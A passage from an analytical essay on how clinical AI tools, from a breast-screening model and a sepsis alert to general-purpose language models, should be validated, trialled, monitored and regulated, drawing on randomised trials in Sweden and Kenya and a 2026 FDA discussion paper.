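The main outcome was interval cancers, shown in the last row. They matter because screening missed them or they grew quickly afterwards, and they tend to be aggressive. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI didn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they did. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

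The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even ones that would never have caused harm. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, in groups of nearly equal size. With 338 detections, sensitivity would have risen to 78% even if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the standard group (93).

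*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the extra detections as a sign of real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, and the AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers. But the trial reported no effect on deaths from breast cancer, and the fall in interval cancers was uncertain, so some of the extra cancers detected may have been harmless.

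### Using a trial's results elsewhere

The trial tested the software together with Swedish radiologists and a particular way of dividing their work, a combination close to what philosophers call an intervention ensemble. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, stress that randomisation shows what caused a difference within a trial, but not that the same difference would appear elsewhere. Showing that requires identifying how the new setting differs and explaining why those differences don't matter.

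Applying the trial's results to a Swedish region with similar scanners and staff is fairly easy. It is harder in Britain, which screens women every three years, because a longer gap gives interval cancers more time to appear. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so the trial's central question of which scans need a second reader rarely applies. An American clinic could take the trial as evidence that the software can help radiologists find cancers, but it couldn't assume that its own interval cancers or workload would change by the same amount.

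Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that there is "a rather low bar to get started" because regions mainly need to connect the software to their existing systems. That may be true of installation, but the London silent trial, which used a different product, shows why a region should also check how many women the software flags before relying on it.

The same caution applies to the sepsis alert. If a trial relied on dedicated nurses, as Sepsis Watch did, a hospital without them could time its ward staff to see whether they respond as quickly.

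### After the software goes live

Hospitals can count alerts and missing results from the first week, but changes in accuracy are much harder to notice. The small hospital has about 12 patients with sepsis a month. If the alert's sensitivity is 0.80, it should catch nine or ten of them, but by chance alone it would catch seven or fewer in a month nearly once a year. Kelly and colleagues found large weekly swings in London for a similar reason. In screening, full results take years because interval cancers appear only later.

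The hospital should monitor both AUC and calibration, because AUC can stay steady while calibration worsens, as with EuroSCORE. It should also track how staff respond and what happens to patients, because a treatment effect can make these accuracy measures better or worse.

Updating a model raises a separate problem, because the existing evidence is about the old version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.7 of the product, which the Swedish trial had used, and the newer version 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations.

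| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for cancers found at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| Cancers found at screening that got the top risk score | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers that got the top risk score | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms by radiologists that got the top risk score | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version was better overall, but of the 200 interval cancers, 24 dropped out of the top score while 23 moved up to it. The percentage with the top score was therefore nearly identical, even though the result changed for almost a quarter of these women. The new version also gave the top score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled. If radiologists take the score as confirmation of their suspicions, false alarms could increase.

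This comparison needed few resources because it used stored scans whose outcomes were already known. A hospital can do the same before each update of the sepsis alert by running both versions on last year's records and closely reviewing the patients whose results change. This check can't show how staff will respond to the new version, so a large change may call for another silent trial or even a new randomised one.

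### Should local checks replace external validation?

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes repeated local testing as the main requirement. A hospital would first test a model on its own past records, then run it without showing clinicians its output, adjust it using the results, and keep checking and updating it for as long as staff used it. Software companies already maintain machine-learning systems this way.

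Their strongest argument concerns models that use information about how a hospital works, such as when doctors order tests. These habits differ so much between hospitals that no one should expect such a model to work equally well everywhere. They write that if a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also point out that two hospitals with similar patients can differ in equipment and procedures, so a local test is still needed even when the patients match.

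*A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) uses "external validation" to mean a test on new data from the population the model is for. It describes this test as necessary, which is close to what Youssef and colleagues want, despite the apparent disagreement. The more important question is whether results from other hospitals still matter once a hospital can test a model itself.

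Test results from other hospitals can make a hospital's own estimate of a model's performance more precise, particularly if the hospital is small and has few cases. Suppose a small hospital measures an AUC of 0.70 for its sepsis alert, with a standard error of 0.05. That result alone is compatible with anything from 0.60 to 0.80. Tests at ten other hospitals suggest that a new hospital's AUC will be around 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.053. Weighting each figure by its precision gives a combined estimate of 0.75, with a range of about 0.68 to 0.82. This estimate is reliable only if the hospital resembles the other ten.

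Large outside studies are also the only realistic way to learn about rare groups, such as dialysis patients who take steroids. Local adjustment has risks too. According to *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of sepsis models, strong results on local data may reflect overfitting, meaning that the model has learned accidental features of that data. A hospital that adjusts the alert should therefore test it on patients whose data it didn't use for the adjustment, which requires collecting more cases.

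Local testing should be a condition of use, but it can't replace testing elsewhere. If each hospital had to do all the testing itself, large hospitals would have tested software and small ones would have to choose between untested software and none. It would be fairer for vendors to test across many hospitals and in rare groups, and for regional networks to pool their sepsis cases. Small hospitals would still have to check their own cut-off, number of alerts and missing data, which takes weeks.

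### Testing advice that nobody has proved

A trial of the sepsis alert has to let staff act on it before anyone knows whether doing so helps. Requiring clinicians to act only on proven advice would therefore prevent the trials needed to prove it.

Taking part in a trial requires less evidence than routine use. A doctor can take part without believing that the alert improves care, provided that informed doctors could reasonably disagree about whether it does, earlier tests have made serious harm unlikely, and someone will stop the trial if harm appears. Patients who take part also help to show whether the alert improves care, which they can't do when a hospital switches on an untested alert and records nothing. Mukundan and colleagues would let regulators authorise such evaluations separately, with safeguards, before allowing wider use.

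Careful trial design can reduce the risk further. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every scan. On the wards, staff could continue their hourly checks and use the alert only to prompt an extra examination. A ward trial designed this way couldn't show whether the hourly checks were still necessary, but good results would make it easier to justify a second trial that reduced them.

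Clinicians may not follow a model's advice closely enough for a trial to test it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive-care clinicians the AI Clinician model's recommendations for treating real past patients with sepsis. The model sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Estimates from past records suggested that such models could greatly reduce deaths if doctors followed them, but nobody had tested this one on current patients.

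Some clinicians ignored the model and some relied on it. Others negotiated, as Sivaraman and colleagues put it, by following part of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying the rest. A doctor might give the recommended fluids but a different dose of the drug, and the model's past record doesn't show how well that combination works. A trial would measure the effect of making the recommendations available, which is what a hospital needs to know before buying the model. If the results were disappointing, researchers would need a record of what doctors did to determine whether the advice was bad or doctors hadn't followed it.

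### Matching use to evidence

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a "Validity Case" for each claim on which they base important decisions. It would state the claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, the people and setting it covers, and the use it supports. It would also name the changes that require a new test and the person who can suspend the software. An assessor would then reach one of four findings:

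- The claim has no clear meaning, so the institution must rewrite or withdraw it.
- The claim is clear but the evidence is too weak, so the institution must collect more, narrow the use or hold back.
- The evidence supports a limited use, and the institution may use the software only in that way.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, so the institution must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions.

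For the sepsis alert, the hospital could establish one claim, that flagged adult inpatients on this ward have about a 30% risk of sepsis, and still have no evidence for a separate claim, that the alert reduces deaths. A claim about dialysis patients would probably receive the second finding, even if the claim about other inpatients received the third.

Mukundan and colleagues say that limits on use must appear in the software and in staff procedures, because a restriction found only in technical documents may have little effect. For dialysis patients, the hospital could replace the score with "not assessed". This may work better than a warning beside the score, because few physicians in the myeloma experiment changed their minds after such a warning.

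Nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases lead to better decisions, and Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that a completed form proves nothing by itself. The proposal's main advantage is that it allows answers between approving a model and rejecting it. The table applies that idea to the sepsis alert. Each row assumes that the alert has passed the test in that row and those in the rows above.

| Evidence | What remains unknown | Use it could justify |
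|---|---|---|
| Tests of equipment, patient groups and missing data | How the alert performs in ordinary use | Further testing, with known problem groups excluded |
| External validation at many hospitals | Where this hospital falls within the range | A silent trial here |
| Silent trial | Precise sensitivity, and how staff will respond | A cut-off and a staffing plan, but no decisions about patients yet |
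| Local validation with at least 62 sepsis cases | Accuracy in small groups, and whether patients benefit | An extra prompt to examine patients or take blood cultures, with the usual checks continuing |
| Randomised trial in a similar setting | Effects with other staff, procedures or software versions | Routine use in the way the trial tested, including fewer checks only if the trial tested that |
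| Continued monitoring, and a new test before each update | Problems too rare or too recent to detect | Continued use within the same limits, with a named person able to suspend it |

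## Can general-purpose language models meet these standards?

The sepsis alert takes a fixed list of measurements and returns one score. A doctor could instead paste the dialysis patient's notes into a large language model and ask whether she has sepsis. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which have learned from vast amounts of text to answer almost any written request.

General-purpose language models do well on tests of medical knowledge. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing exam questions correctly. Two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 89.6% and 88.4%. In realistic medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical products just over 60%. But an exam score doesn't measure how often a model is right about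 sepsis in dialysis patients when it works from the kind of notes a doctor has.

### Operating conditions without a fixed task

The alert can have a sensitivity of 0.80 because it has one task and every output is either right or wrong. A doctor might use a chatbot for many tasks in one shift, such as checking a dose, drafting a letter and listing possible causes of a fever, and its developer may have tested none of them. Two doctors will describe the same patient in different words, and the model can answer even identical words differently because it usually chooses each word of its answer partly at random. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* adds that many medical products rely on another company's AI, and that company may update it after the product goes on sale.

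Most of the earlier definition of operating conditions still applies. Equipment matters less when the input is text, though the software that supplies the notes has a similar role. The definition also needs to include the task and the prompt (the instructions that accompany the patient's details).

Developers can state all of these if they build a product around one task. AI Consult, for example, checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of it, and Michigan Public (2026) identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

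| Condition | AI Consult in the trial | A doctor using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking the notes of a clinic visit | Whatever the doctor asks |
| Prompt | Built into the software | Different each time |
| Data | Notes in Penda's record system | Whatever the doctor includes |
| Patients | Primary care patients, 98.5% of them aged 55 or under | Anyone |
| Users | Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma | Any clinician |
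| Period | April to July 2025 | Today |
| Version | AI Consult 2.0, using GPT-4o | Whatever the supplier is running |

A hospital can test a language model in the same way as any other model if it fixes the version, the prompt and the type of notes, and requires a yes-or-no answer about sepsis. The hospital can then measure the model's sensitivity and specificity on old records or in a silent trial.

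Model updates make these standards harder to meet. The small hospital with 3,000 admissions a year needs about five months to see 62 patients with sepsis. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, a silent trial of that size will never finish on one version. The hospital could run each new version on stored notes instead, but it would need a contract requiring the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the old version available until the test is over.

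### Plausible answers that miss the context

Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) describe what they call contextual errors in *One Patient, Many Contexts*. *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, a version of the paper published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, defines these errors as outputs that "appear plausible but miss critical patient or situational information". One cause is dataset shift. Another is training data drawn largely from general medical literature, exam questions and narrow tasks, which leave out much of what makes real care complicated.

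An earlier version of AI Consult made some errors that could look reasonable to someone who didn't know the place, the shorthand or the patient. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by physicians of 1,469 records from 2024. In one case the model treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. In another patient's notes, it expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". It also failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen.

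Such errors were uncommon. The reviewers found invented or inaccurate statements in 3.4% of responses, and judged that 99% of responses agreed entirely or mostly with local guidelines. But they could compare the advice only with the notes. If a clinician had missed a symptom, the model's advice might fit the notes and still be wrong for the patient.

A language model's sensible answer can also conflict with a hospital's own protocols or with the list of drugs it stocks. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns of this in teaching, but the same conflict can arise in treatment.

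Li and colleagues find limits in each of the usual remedies. A clinician can put more context in the prompt, but this takes time and requires knowing what matters. A doctor who overlooks the effect of steroids, for example, may not mention them. Developers can train the model further on local cases, but these often include few patients from small groups, and the extra training can make the model worse at other tasks. Developers can also let the model look up documents, but this helps only if someone has written the relevant ones.

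Their own proposal is "context switching", in which a model adjusts to the specialty, the population and the available data as it answers, without further training. This is a plan for future research and has not been tested. A model that could do this would work in more places, but each hospital would still need evidence of how well it adapted there.

### Rewording a question or leaving something out

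Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, who rewrote multiple-choice medical questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers". The medical facts stayed the same, but the accuracy of leading models dropped sharply, in some cases by more than a third. The new format may be harder for people too, since they have to rule out every other option instead of recognising a familiar one. Still, a drop that large suggests some of the original score came from recognising the usual answer.

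A doctor might try to guard against this by asking the same question in several ways. Whether that works depends on the type of error. Suppose a model gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right. If each wording carries its own independent 10% chance of a wrong answer, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 2.8%:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

But if the model gets the same tenth of questions wrong however they are worded, asking each question three ways leaves the error rate at 10%. On those questions, the doctor gets the same wrong answer three times and may trust it more. Contextual errors are likely to persist in this way, because rewording a question doesn't add the missing fact.

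Stanford Medicine also reports that models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions, work from incomplete details or revise a decision as new facts emerged. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, adding a patient's clinical details to a scan raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6% to 24.0%, but also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The models often relied more on the text than on the image, even when the text was vague.

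That study tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and newer ones may score far higher. Its method will stay useful longer than its percentages. A hospital can take 100 old cases, delete one fact from each or reword the notes, and count how many of the model's answers change. This takes as little work as the tests with missing blood results.

### Does written reasoning justify the answer?

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads up to the final answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinicians shouldn't treat these steps as an explanation, even though they look like the one the sepsis alert lacks.

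Generating reasoning steps can make a language model's answers more accurate, because the model uses the steps as input when it produces the answer. But studies have found that the steps don't always reflect what determined the answer. Users may not see the full steps, since some products show a summary written by a smaller model.

Lack and colleagues worry more about what readers infer from fluent reasoning. We can sensibly expect a person who explains one case well to handle similar cases, because the same understanding lies behind both. Readers who make the same inference about a model commit what Lack and colleagues call the fallacy of composition, taking success at one task as proof of competence at others that nobody has tested. Lack and colleagues conclude, as London did about unexplained drugs, that clinical studies are what justify using a tool, and they would discourage people from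 asking models for reasons.

Their paper presents an argument rather than experimental results, and they don't claim that displayed reasoning always makes people defer. In one study they cite, explanations made laypeople more likely to accept wrong advice about skin conditions, while experienced physicians resisted it better. The radiology study gives their concern some support. In 70.2% of answers, the model's description of the image fitted its diagnosis, whether or not the scan showed those features. A clinician who read only the text could not have told whether the features were there.

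However, discouraging all reasons goes too far. Suppose a model writes that the woman's creatinine is high because of her kidney failure, that steroids can raise the white cell count, and that someone should look at her dialysis line. Her doctor can check each claim against the chart, medical knowledge and the patient herself. If the claims are true, they are good reasons to examine the line, even if they didn't influence the model's answer.

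A model's reasoning can justify a decision to the extent that the doctor can check it. It can't show that the model is reliable, and the doctor may not notice what it leaves out. If it omits steroids, for example, every sentence could be true and the conclusion still wrong.

### Trials in real clinics

The Penda trial is the strongest evidence on how language models affect patients. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to use Penda's record system with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

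Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction probably reversed because the two groups had different shares of each clinic's patients. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without it. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted result ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial can't establish whether AI Consult prevented any failures. Its best estimate was five fewer per 1,000 patients, and Epocrates reports that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

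The trial's safety results were reassuring. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to the software. Experts also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with AI, and the gains were similar for the diagnosis and the completeness of the notes. But prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly improve.

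The effect may have been limited partly because officers often didn't follow good advice. When the software detected a serious problem, it raised a red alert. The experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 634 of those the advice had been good.

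In the review of 2024 records, officers had been more willing to accept bad advice. The model made 115 potentially harmful recommendations, and 67 of them influenced the final notes. It reduced a risk in 118 cases, only about a fifth of those in which the officer's own notes contained one. Follow-up found that the bad advice had harmed no patients. The two studies used different versions of AI Consult and different samples, so they don't show whether officers became better or worse at judging its advice.

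Better notes may not mean better care. An earlier Penda study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, but its results, like the trial's ratings, came from reviewing notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether such reviews can be trusted. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers wrote a plan for each of 660 patients and then revised it after a language model commented. A physician examined and treated the same patients, and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. (A software error spoiled the blinding for the first 169 patients, so these judgements cover the other 491.)

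Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model's advice was helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The advice led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones.

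Missing information was part of the problem, because the model's advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded. But this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's. The study was small, and the physicians could have been wrong. It also couldn't measure effects on patients' health, because the physicians decided all the treatment. Even so, the results are a good reason to give less weight to the better notes in Kenya.

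Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, suggests why a model might write good notes without improving care. Let π be a rule for choosing a treatment *T* for a patient with characteristics *X*, and let *U* be how well the patient does. The best rule is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,U(T,X)$$

A system that learns by imitation looks instead for the rule closest to π₀, which is what clinicians already do:

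$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

KL measures how far apart the two rules are. The second formula doesn't contain *U*, so if doctors tend to prescribe statins to the wrong people, a model that imitates them perfectly will too. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, but a highly rated answer won't necessarily leave the patient healthiest. Only studies that measure patients' outcomes can show the difference.

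Even a clearly positive result from the Penda trial would have been hard to apply to the woman on dialysis. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis were over 55, and she is a 70-year-old hospital inpatient. OpenAI had also released several newer models by the time the results appeared in June 2026. The trial didn't test those models, which may well give better advice.

### Assessing software like a clinician

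In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the agency had yet authorised such a device. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA has given a "breakthrough" designation to at least two products that draft chest X-ray reports. The designation speeds up review but isn't approval.

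The central problem in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI is that nobody can test every input a generative AI device might receive. The paper proposes assessing the device's competence, much as medical boards assess doctors. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes the agency's reasoning that clinicians "are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". Examiners instead test a sample of clinicians' knowledge and reasoning.

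Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages of evaluation. In benchmarking, the developer would test the device's medical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to cope with new situations, without involving patients. In clinical confirmation, the developer would show that the device works in real or realistic conditions, using anything from a test on past records or a silent trial to a randomised trial, depending on the risk. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, so a tool that offers background information would need less evidence than one that orders treatment by itself.

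Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the language model inside it. This is sensible, because the prompt and the record system can change the answers. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options such as repeating the benchmarks periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output. But the Penda trial, a randomised trial with nearly 10,000 patients, couldn't settle whether a device helped, so routine monitoring after sale is unlikely to detect a modest harm.

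The proposal drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In a press release, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. That fits the FDA's general approach of requiring more evidence for riskier devices, but Covington notes that the discussion paper doesn't say how much testing each level of risk would require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also supports a framework based on independence and consequences, but warns that badly judged rules could delay useful products.

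Lawyers have questioned whether the FDA has the power to do this. The agency's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper doesn't address whether existing law would be enough. According to the Mondaq article on the break with the past, Congress would almost certainly have to change the law. One difficulty is that 510(k) clearance requires a device to have the same intended use as an older one, and general competence is not an intended use. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and fears of confusion between regulators. US states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so software that practises medicine could be regulated by both or by neither.

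Any new rules may also not cover ordinary chatbots. Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices. A doctor who consults a chatbot could be using a product that no regulator has assessed for medical use.

### General competence or each use?

The best argument for certifying competence is that validating every use is impossible. To test 20 tasks in five patient groups, with 62 relevant cases for each combination, a hospital would need 6,200 cases, and it would have to repeat the work for every new version of the model. Nobody demands this of newly qualified doctors, who are allowed to work even though they will meet many illnesses that never came up in an exam. Some general-purpose models have also beaten specialised products, which suggests that broad ability can carry over to medical tasks too.

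Examiners can judge a doctor from a sample of tasks partly because they know which abilities usually go together in people. Someone who can interpret a difficult blood result can almost certainly notice that a patient is unconscious, so exams needn't test for that. A language model may interpret the blood result but fail at something that seems easier, such as reading a local abbreviation. Doctors also spend years under supervision, whereas a supplier can replace a model with a new version overnight. Before regulators rely on a sample of tasks, they need evidence that a model's success on those tasks predicts its success on others.

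The two approaches would justify different kinds of reliance. If a regulator had certified only a model's general competence, a clinician could treat its answer like a suggestion from a knowledgeable colleague who had never met the patient. The suggestion might be a good reason to consider another diagnosis, look something up or order a harmless test. It wouldn't give the clinician a probability of sepsis to compare with the 10% treatment threshold, or justify stopping a nurse's hourly checks.

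If a hospital had validated a fixed version of a language model, with a fixed prompt, for detecting sepsis on its own wards, its clinicians could use the measured sensitivity and specificity to decide whom to treat, as with any other alert. Those figures would not support using the same model to choose a dose.

Hospitals could sensibly require general competence for every medical use, and also require validation for the specific use when staff will act on an answer they can't check. The FDA's two stages could work this way, but much depends on how narrowly the use is defined for clinical confirmation. If the agency accepted "supporting diagnosis in adults" as a single use, the doctor treating the woman on dialysis would learn little more from the confirmation than from a leaflet that says "adult inpatients".
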